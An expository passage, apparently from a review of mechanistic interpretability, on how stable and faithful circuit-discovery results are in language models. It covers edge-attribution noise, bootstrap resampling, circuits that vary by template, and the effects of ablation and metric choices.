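In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the exact scores is about half their mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, an edge with a mean of 1.00 scores between 0.5 and 1.5 on about two-thirds of the prompts. They conclude that an edge's effect is a random quantity rather than a fixed property of the edge, which is a good reason to distrust a circuit found on a single sentence. An average over $n$ prompts is much steadier, because its standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, this edge's average has a standard error of 0.05.

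EAP adds its own error on every prompt, and the standard deviation of its scores often exceeds the mean. Suppose EAP and exact patching both give a mean score of 1.00, but the standard deviation across prompts is 1.00 for EAP and 0.50 for exact patching. If the approximation error is unrelated to the true effect, it accounts for three-quarters of EAP's variance ($1.00 - 0.25 = 0.75$), and EAP needs four times as many prompts to reach the same standard error. EAP still needs far fewer runs in total, because exact patching of GPT-2 small takes about 10,000 times as many runs per prompt.

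More prompts only help with errors that cancel out, and not with a gradient that is too small on every prompt.

Some of the spread may be harmless, because the scores of different edges tend to rise and fall together. Wu and colleagues point out that if a set of edges carries everything that passes from the input to the output, the edges' conductance scores add up to the total change in the model's performance. The scores are therefore larger overall on prompts where the model's preference changes more. Within one template, Wu and colleagues found that most of the increase goes to edges that were already important, and that the ranking stays similar. They studied conductance, not exact patching, but a shared change of scale would affect the ranking very little under either method.

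### How a cutoff magnifies small differences

Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true means of 1.00 and 0.95. The researcher averages each score over 100 prompts. If each standard deviation is half the mean and the errors are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.475^2}}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.069.$$

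The true difference, 0.05, is about 0.72 of a standard error, so the weaker edge ranks higher in about 23% of samples. If each standard deviation equals the mean, as it can with EAP, the standard error doubles and the order reverses about 36% of the time. Reducing reversals to 5% would require about 515 prompts with the smaller standard deviation and about 2,060 with the larger.

The 23% depends heavily on the assumption that the two edges' errors are independent. Researchers score all edges on the same prompts, so the errors can be correlated. If the correlation were 0.8, the 23% would fall to about 5%. If one edge instead matters mainly on the prompts where the other doesn't, the correlation is negative and reversals become more common.

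Edges far from the cutoff rarely cross it when the sample changes. Even with standard deviations as large as the means, an edge with a mean of 0.50 would overtake one with a mean of 1.00 in only a few samples per million. Repeated analyses should therefore find the same core of edges and differ mainly in those near the cutoff. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, found roughly this in image classifiers, using a procedure modelled on ACDC. They extracted 20 circuits for each of ten object classes, each from a different sample of 128 images. Of all the edges, 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same class, and edges leaving attention heads were disproportionately unstable. The average Jaccard index also rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 images to 128, as one would expect from sampling error.

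The selection rule can magnify a small change further. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 highest-scoring edges and add more, up to 2,000, until the set contains a complete path from input to output. Edges that aren't on a complete path are then removed, so whether an edge is kept depends on its neighbours as well as its own score. If a path has three edges and each is independently selected in 90% of samples, the whole path is selected in only 73%.

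### The resampling experiment

To measure the combined effect, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer and larger model from Meta) and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and completing a later year. They varied the prompts by drawing 100 bootstrap resamples from an existing dataset, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing. They then computed the Jaccard index for pairs of circuits, of which 100 circuits give 4,950.

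The mean index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues also report the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. It averaged 0.440 for the bootstrap, 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases.

These averages don't all cover the same experiments. The first two cover eight combinations of model and task, while the figure for paraphrases covers five, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. On those five combinations, the bootstrap averages only 0.43 and new datasets average 0.75. The individual results vary widely:

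| Task | Model | Jaccard index, bootstrap | Jaccard index, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
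| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The perfect scores in the last row are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because with the standard settings the GPT-2 circuit for agreement has only one edge, and the prompts are two-word phrases such as "The worker". Without this row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. The Llama circuits for agreement are among the more stable ones, but their outputs contradict the full model's on about three-quarters of the prompts.

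The mean can also be far from the values for most pairs of circuits. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap index has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, so some pairs are nearly identical while others share almost nothing.

Circuits from GPT-2 had lower errors and higher overlap than those from the Llama models, and instruction training made no systematic difference. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuit discovery may be harder in larger and more capable models, which are the ones people most want to explain. But GPT-2 and Llama differ in more than size, and comparing one small model with two closely related larger ones can't show which difference is responsible.

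In a summary for general readers, Méloux and colleagues write that two researchers studying the same model and task could easily reach completely different conclusions. The average bootstrap result is less extreme, since two circuits of equal size would still share about 72% of their edges. Their description does fit the worst pairs and some of the results below.

### Why the bootstrap looks worst

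A bootstrap resample has as many prompts as the original dataset, drawn from it at random with replacement. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, give the chance that a particular data point appears in a resample of size $n$:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx 0.632.$$

A resample of 1,000 prompts therefore contains only about 632 different ones, some of them two or more times.

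When edge scores are plain averages over prompts, the absence of some prompts from each bootstrap resample doesn't seem to explain the low overlap. If an edge's score has variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts, the difference between its averages in two new samples of $n$ prompts has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The variance is almost exactly the same for two bootstrap resamples of one dataset, because the repeated and missing prompts imitate the variation between new samples. If anything, bootstrap circuits should agree more, because all the resamples share the chance features of one dataset.

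Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020), in *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, simulated the choice of variables for medical regression models, which resembles the choice of edges for a circuit. Subsampling, which draws a smaller set of the data without replacement, gave consistent estimates of how often a procedure would select each variable on new data, but the bootstrap did not.

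The bootstrap can mislead by producing circuits with more irrelevant edges than new data would. Suppose an edge has a true mean of zero, and a rule keeps every edge whose average lies more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. With new samples, the rule would keep this edge about 16% of the time. A bootstrap average contains the sampling error of the original dataset plus the error added by resampling, so its variance around zero is twice as large, and the rule would keep the edge about 32% of the time. Méloux and colleagues select edges by rank rather than by a fixed threshold, so the effect on their results may be smaller.

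None of this accounts for the circuit errors. On IOI, the circuits from Llama-3.2-1B give a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and on 15% with new datasets. Drawing prompts differently from the same source shouldn't change the error that much. A more likely explanation is that the datasets differ. For IOI and the year task, Méloux and colleagues used an existing dataset from Hanna and colleagues together with a separate prompt generator. For agreement, they name only a generator. The index is higher with new datasets than with the bootstrap by 0.18 to 0.47 on IOI and the year task, but by at most 0.14 on agreement. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and a difference in the number of prompts could have a similar effect.

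The figures 0.561 and 0.790 therefore don't measure how much of the instability the bootstrap itself adds. Measuring that would require taking the resamples and the new samples from the same generator, with the same number of prompts in each. The bootstrap is still useful when a researcher has only one dataset and can't generate more.

### Changing the settings on fixed prompts

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the analysis. They compared four ways of scoring edges. Besides EAP, they used EAP-IG along a path of inputs, EAP-IG along a path of activations, and a "clean-corrupted" variant that uses only the two ends of the path. They also changed how to combine scores (by sum or median) and which value replaces a removed edge's activation. For each task, they compared the seven resulting circuits with the median circuit of the group. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct,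 with the number of edges followed by the Jaccard index with the median circuit:

| Scoring | Combination | Replacement value | Later year | IOI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Counterfactual | 23 (0.417) | 3 (0.286) | 18 (0.536) |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Counterfactual | 17 (0.098) | 12 (0.125) | 24 (0.531) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Counterfactual | 10 (0.086) | 6 (1.000) | 21 (0.840) |
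| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average | 28 (1.000) | 7 (0.182) | 24 (0.960) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average by position | 33 (0.298) | 6 (1.000) | 22 (0.808) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Counterfactual | 16 (0.571) | 7 (0.182) | 25 (1.000) |
| Clean-corrupted | Sum | Counterfactual | 16 (0.419) | 9 (0.071) | 16 (0.577) |

The lowest value, 0.071, comes from a circuit of nine edges and one of six that share only one edge. But on agreement, every setting gave an index above 0.5. Changing several settings at once on GPT-2 small also produced a wide variety of circuits.

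Two circuits can have a low index without contradicting each other, because one may contain the other. The index of 0.571 for the year task comes from a 16-edge circuit that lies entirely inside the 28-edge median circuit. The base Llama model on IOI is a more extreme case. The clean-corrupted variant returned a circuit of 448 edges that contains all seven edges of the median circuit, and their index is only 0.016.

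Circuits with little in common often had the same error. On IOI, five of the seven circuits had an error of 0.69, including the one that shares a single edge with the median circuit. The model may have several equally good explanations, or the circuits from the five settings that use counterfactual values may carry so little of the signal that the model behaves as it would on the counterfactual prompt. The second possibility would explain why, on each task, these five settings gave almost the same KL divergence from the full model, whichever edges they selected. It would also mean that the edges that differ between these settings don't explain the behaviour. Comparing the errors with that of an empty circuit would test this.

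### Noise as the intervention

In another test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the usual intervention with noise added to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). They tried nine noise strengths from 0.01 to 5 on both IOI and the year task. As the noise grew, the circuit error generally rose and the Jaccard index fell. Above a strength of 0.5, the circuits became more alike again but performed poorly, so choosing a noise level by stability alone could produce a reproducible circuit that doesn't do the task.

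The results varied most, relative to their averages, at a noise strength of about 0.2, where the error was still fairly low. Méloux and colleagues recommend this strength as a starting point for stress tests of GPT-2 small. Other models would need their own sweep, because the effect of a given amount of noise depends on the scale of the embeddings.

### Is 0.8 a reasonable minimum?

Méloux and colleagues propose a minimum index of 0.8. Under the bootstrap, only the one-edge circuit for agreement in GPT-2 reaches it, but with new datasets, four of the eight combinations do. Llama-3.2-1B on IOI scores 0.39 under the bootstrap and 0.86 on new datasets, so the threshold means little unless the researcher also states where the prompts came from and how many there were.

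Small circuits can fail because of a single edge. If two circuits each have seven edges and differ in one, they share six of eight distinct edges, and the index is 0.75. Circuits of equal size need at least nine edges each to differ by one and still reach 0.8. Very large circuits can pass by chance. Two random selections that each keep 90% of a network's edges have an expected index of about 0.82, even though they contain no information about the task.

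*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which studies further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, includes two measures that help with these problems. The first divides the index by its expected value for random circuits of the same sizes. The second, containment, is the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger one. Across seeds of the procedure, the IOI circuits had a median index of 0.53, well below 0.8, but this was 205 times the chance value, and the median containment was 0.93. Two circuits of 60 and 101 edges that share 56 would have about the same index and containment. The IOI circuits differ mostly in how many edges they include, which is a much smaller problem than differing in which edges matter.

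A circuit with a high index can still be unfaithful. On the agreement task, Llama-3.2-1B reaches an index of 0.80 with new datasets, but the circuit error is 0.77. A threshold of 0.8 is a useful convention if it gets researchers to repeat their analyses and publish the overlap. If it is used as a pass mark, the index should be reported with the circuit sizes, the chance value, the containment and the error.

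### Estimator noise and non-identifiability

Méloux and colleagues distinguish estimator noise from non-identifiability. With estimator noise, there is one target, the circuit the procedure would select given the true means, and the procedure misses it by chance because the sample is limited. More prompts reduce this noise, and better scoring formulas such as CEAP can too, but more prompts of the same kind don't resolve non-identifiability.

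With fixed settings, EAP-IG has a single target circuit unless edges tie exactly at the cutoff. Differences between bootstrap resamples therefore come from the estimator, even if the model contains several mechanisms that could each perform the task alone.

In an earlier version of the paper, Méloux and colleagues noted that the overlaps for GPT-2 appeared to cluster around several values. They took this as a sign that discovery can find distinct, stable circuits, and compared it to non-identifiability. A simpler explanation is the selection rule. If one edge that completes a path lies close to the cutoff, some resamples will include the whole path and others will omit it. The circuits then fall into two groups even though the procedure has only one target.

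Repeating the analysis with larger samples would help decide between these explanations. If the groups merge as the number of prompts grows, the cause was noise near the cutoff. If different scoring methods still return different circuits when each has enough prompts to be stable, and all those circuits reproduce the model's behaviour well, non-identifiability becomes the better explanation. The circuits in the settings table don't meet that standard, because each comes from a single dataset and many reproduce the behaviour badly.

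## Does a model use different circuits for different wordings of one task?

With fixed settings and enough prompts, circuit discovery converges on one circuit. That circuit describes an average over every wording in the prompt set, but the procedure doesn't check whether the model handles all the wordings the same way. If the model handles them differently, some of the variation between circuits reflects real differences in how it processes them.

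### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and colleagues looked for such differences by using CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. They used 1,000 prompts for one task, written in many templates. For most of the tasks, they made the circuits large enough to bring the average unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and its ideal value of 1, below 0.2. They then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

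For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost nothing with circuits from the other group. Noise in the scores can't easily explain this, because it would also have made circuits within a group differ.

The templates differ in more than wording, though. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the subject comes near the start, so the model has to carry the subject's plural number to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers the parent", which should continue with a verb such as "likes", the subject is the last word, so the information is already there. This difference alone could require different edges. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their circuits for these two prompts, with 712 and 754 edges, have an index of only 0.13.

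They also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and the later-year task, both in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. These results are less clear-cut. The "templates" of the year task have the same wording but differ in the tens digit of the starting year, and their circuits form a smooth continuum, which is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the network.

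### Name order in one model, phrasing in another

These results all come from scores that compare a prompt with a counterfactual. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found that circuits depend on the form of the prompt, using a method that needs no counterfactual. Their method, ACC++, traces what makes each attention head attend to a particular token. Before normalisation, the attention that a head pays from token $d$ to token $s$ is

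$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s,$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens and $\Omega$ is a matrix computed from the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, each of which is a possible channel from earlier components to this head. The tracing then works as follows:

1. List every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal.
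2. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention.
3. Remove them, starting from the top, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI sentences with 15 phrasings and two name orders. The answer is the first name when the sentence starts with "When Mary and John", as in the standard example, and the second when it starts with "When John and Mary". GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, and phrasing made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the phrasing. So a rewording that has no clear effect on the circuit in one model may change it in another.

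A list of components does not show some of the differences. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a Name Mover Head, takes part in both name orders but receives different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the Name Mover Head responds to that mark. When the answer is the first name, the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model generated these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

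How similar two circuits look depends on the level of detail. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this on six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each prompt, then measured the share of its parts that also appeared in at least half of the other circuits for the same task. The median share was 88.6% for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

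### What an average over wordings describes

Suppose a model handles template A and template B with mostly different edges, and the prompt set contains equal numbers of each:

| Edge | Effect in template A | Effect in template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

A three-edge circuit based on the averages contains edges 1, 3 and 5. The best circuit for template A is 1, 2 and 5, and the best for template B is 3, 4 and 5. So for each template, the averaged circuit lacks one edge that the template needs (2 for A, 4 for B) and contains one that it doesn't use (3 for A, 1 for B). If edges 1 and 2 lie on the same path, losing edge 2 breaks the path, and the circuit may fail on template A altogether. Averaging can also hide an edge completely if its effect is 0.5 in one template and −0.5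 in the other.

A larger circuit has room for both mechanisms, which creates a different problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists the objects in several labelled boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges:

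| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It is largely two circuits joined together, which can't be detected from its faithfulness. An ordinary prompt set with several templates could produce the same kind of mixture unnoticed.

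Averaging works well when the wordings share a mechanism. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that they do in *Beyond Patching*. Their method averages gradients over paraphrases of each prompt and treats differences between the paraphrases as noise. It did about as well as EAP-type methods, or better, on twelve tasks, so the paraphrases probably shared much of their mechanism.

### Is a complete circuit for a task out of reach?

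Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because a task can be worded in countless ways and different templates activate different circuits. If they are right, engineers who edit a circuit to change a model's behaviour can't predict how the model will behave on templates they haven't tried.

Wu and colleagues applied the circuit from the "senators" prompt to the "teachers" prompt. The full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability. With the "senators" circuit, the difference was −0.22, so the circuit failed to transfer. Wu and colleagues conclude that it pushed the model in the opposite direction, but a circuit that carries none of the signal would also give a negative difference. It would leave the model's output as it would be on the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other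 verb form. They don't report the difference on that prompt, so the example doesn't establish that the circuit reversed the behaviour. Transfer mostly worked in the other direction. The "teachers" circuit gave a difference of 0.26 on the "senators" prompt, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

The general argument also has a gap, because a few circuits could handle countless templates. The agreement experiment used about 30 templates and found two groups. If new templates keep falling into those groups, two circuits would cover the task.

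Low overlap doesn't show that a circuit will fail on another wording, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for instance, obtained different circuits from rare and common words but found no reliable evidence that the computations differed. The direct test is to run the circuit on the other wording. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. The variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did.

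One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism contains the other. In Llama, a circuit for sums of three numbers also covered sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two didn't cover sums of three. The median overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer, so overlap is a poor predictor of transfer.

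The best counterexample comes from subject–verb agreement itself. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for Pythia-1b, using only sentences of the form "The key to the cabinet". They measured necessity as the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when average values replace the circuit's activations. They measured sufficiency as how far the preference shifts when the circuit's activations come from the same sentence with its subject switched from plural to singular, or the reverse. A sufficiency of 100% means the shift is as large as the one caused by changing the subject itself.

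| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb to the template, and they don't regard it as the complete mechanism. They also chose some of the neurons by hand, and their model was larger than the ones in which Wu and colleagues mapped the agreement circuits. Still, a small circuit from one template controlled most of the behaviour in several others.

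Milder rewordings often have little effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits in models that rate text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as drawing new data did, which agrees with the paraphrase results of Méloux and colleagues. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields lowered the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. *RESCUE* (2026) describes circuits that contribute to reasoning errors. Disabling each circuit on rephrased problems raised accuracy in all ten combinations of model and error type, but the gains ranged from 8 to 66 percentage points.

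These results support Wu and colleagues' warning that claims about a task's circuit need testing on other templates, but not the broader claim that a comprehensive circuit is unattainable. Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That would make "one circuit per task" true by definition, but researchers would still need a way to find out which prompts belong together. Rai and colleagues tried grouping prompts by their edge scores. This separated the variants in all seven pairs that didn't transfer in either direction, but for the other pairs the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

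### Do sparser models merge their circuits?

A model trained to keep most of its weights at zero has less room for redundant mechanisms, so it might have to use one circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on models of Python code that other researchers had trained with different numbers of non-zero weights. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it had to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". These are average Jaccard indices between circuits for prompts from different templates:

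| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Ordinary dense model | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Overlap rises as the number of non-zero weights falls. But the dense model in the last row is the closest match in test loss to the sparse model with 3.7 million weights, and it has as much overlap as that model on one task and more on the other. Sparsity therefore doesn't seem to produce more unified circuits at a given level of performance.

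The rise within the sparse series may not reflect unification either, because the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks increased by a similar amount. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sparser models may reuse the same parts for unrelated purposes, but leave the question open. A simpler reason could be that they kept about 5.2% of the edges in every model. If fewer edges carry any signal in a sparser model, two circuits of that size will share more edges whatever the task.

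An overlap between templates is therefore hard to interpret unless it is compared with the overlap between tasks. Li and Subramani found the same problem in ordinary models. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt, but EAP-IG circuits for different tasks also overlapped, with an average index of 0.56. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as disabling that task's own circuit.

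### Circuit stability as a property of the model

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses differences between circuits to study the model. If a model has learned a general method for a task, it should use the same circuit for every version of the task. "Stability" here describes the model's consistency across those versions, not whether an explanation stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect it.

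Sun avoids cutoffs by working with a "soft circuit", which gives every edge a score and drops none:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $M_{\{e\}}(x)$ is its output after the ablation of edge $e$, $y$ is the right answer and $L$ measures performance. The researcher then divides the task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and computes a soft circuit $c_s$ for each subtask $s$. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

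$$\inf_{\mathcal{S} \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim \mathcal{S}}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon.$$

$K$ measures the similarity of two soft circuits. Sun uses the rank correlation, which is 1 when the edges are in the same order in both circuits. The expectation averages this over pairs of subtasks, giving more weight to common subtasks. $\mathcal{P}$ contains the ways of dividing the task that the researcher wants to consider, and the infimum means that even the division with the lowest average similarity has to pass.

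In the main case study, Gemma-2-2b added two numbers of one to eight digits each, and each of the 64 combinations of lengths was a separate subtask. Linking subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave roughly five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't change the answer. The order also affected the model's accuracy, which was 70% when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one and 47% when the numbers were swapped.

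A model should sometimes use different circuits for different wordings, as Sun's study of logical expressions in phi-1.5 illustrates. When an expression contains only "not", adding parentheses doesn't change its value, so the circuit should stay the same. The model used different circuits, and its accuracy dropped by 40% with parentheses. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value, so different circuits are appropriate. Accuracy dropped much less in this case.

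In a third study, prompting two larger models to reason step by step raised their accuracy and circuit stability on sports questions. Sun divided these questions at random, so this result measures sampling variation rather than consistency between kinds of question. All three studies are correlational and cover few models, and a harder subtask could change both the circuit and the accuracy.

### Why faithfulness varies between prompts

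Even when a circuit is faithful on average, its score can be terrible on a single prompt. Let $Q_F$ be the effect in the full model, meaning the change in its preference between the counterfactual and the original prompt, and let $Q_C$ be the same change for the circuit. Unfaithfulness is then

$$U = \frac{|Q_C - Q_F|}{|Q_F|}.$$

If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 0.20/0.01 = 20. If the effects are 0.60 and 0.40, the gap is still 0.20, but unfaithfulness is only 0.33 because the gap is divided by 0.60 instead of 0.01.

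Wu and colleagues found this pattern in practice. In one agreement template, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. Each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging over dissimilar prompts can't have caused the high score. The extreme scores occurred on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, and the raw gap tended to be smaller there.

Dividing by a small number is only part of the explanation. As the effect gets stronger, most of the increase comes from the edges that already mattered most. On prompts with a weak effect, importance is spread more evenly across edges, so a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of it.

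A single prompt's score can also get worse as the circuit grows. For the prompt that reached 20, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. A small circuit can match the full model on one prompt by coincidence, and adding a real part of the mechanism can undo the match.

A very high score is usually harmless if the full model hardly responds to the cue and the raw gap is small compared with the effect on typical prompts. It matters more if the researcher wants to explain the weak response itself. An effect of 0.01 could be the sum of 0.21 from some edges and −0.20 from others, and a circuit that lacks the opposing edges would give 0.21. Yao and colleagues found this kind of opposition in their agreement circuit, where five neurons work against the correct verb. Disabling them raised the model's preference for that verb by about a quarter.

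Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, so that a few extreme prompts don't dominate the result. For the two prompts above, the average of the separate scores is about 10. The circuit is off by 0.20 on each prompt, but in opposite directions, so adding first gives totals of 0.61 for both the model and the circuit, and an unfaithfulness of zero. Errors can also cancel across templates if a circuit's effect is too large in one and too small in another, so researchers should also report the raw gap for each template.

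## How much of the result depends on the analyst's settings?

An analyst makes many decisions when finding and scoring a circuit, such as whether to average before or after dividing. Most of these decisions have several defensible options, and published studies differ in which they use.

### What the analyst has to decide

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, which can be zero, random noise, an average over other prompts, or the output on a counterfactual prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains why zeros and averages give different results. A head's output is the sum of its average over a reference set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head's output is the same on every prompt, mean ablation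 hardly affects the model, even when the model can't work without that head.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) applies this to the IOI task, where every prompt calls for a name. Zero ablation suits an analyst who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that recognises that a name is needed. Mean ablation leaves that mechanism in place, so the circuit covers only the choice between the names.

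The counterfactual also determines what the circuit explains. For multiple-choice questions, one benchmark builds its counterfactuals by changing the option labels from letters to numbers. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the resulting circuits consist mainly of label-matching edges. A counterfactual that breaks the link between the question and its options produces a circuit with edges that connect the two, which is closer to what most people would call answering the question.

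The choice of counterfactual sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four counterfactuals for a protein model that detects repeated sequences. The circuits found with one counterfactual were largely contained in those found with the others, and the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. One would expect this if all four counterfactuals remove the same cue in different ways.

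The analyst also chooses between ablating whole components and ablating the edges between them. Ablating a head changes the input of every later component that uses its output, while ablating an edge changes the input of only one.

The result also depends on how the analyst measures performance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, where its accuracy was 99.5%, and on arithmetic, where it was zero. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it can't show any damage from ablation on the arithmetic task. On the copying task, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. The log-probability of the right answer shows the damage in both cases.

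Finally, the analyst chooses a scoring method and a cutoff. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

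### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues showed early on that such choices matter. They kept other researchers' published circuits unchanged and varied only the test of faithfulness. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two agreed on all six of these points: the size of the units, whether to ablate components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

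Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference when the output of each head outside the circuit is replaced with its average at each token position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, the median score rose to well over 100%, which means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name was larger than the full model's. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges, so the edge test matches their hypothesis best.

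Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Replacing activations with counterfactual values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Computing those averages from more prompts raised the score, and calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging across prompts raised it substantially.

The sports circuit shows how a replacement value can change the meaning of a score. Pythia-2.8B has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. With everything replaced by averages, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With everything replaced by counterfactual values, it is never right, because the counterfactual always names an athlete from a different sport and so supplies a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with counterfactual values. A score of 0% can therefore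 mean that the circuit carries too little signal to overcome the wrong answer.

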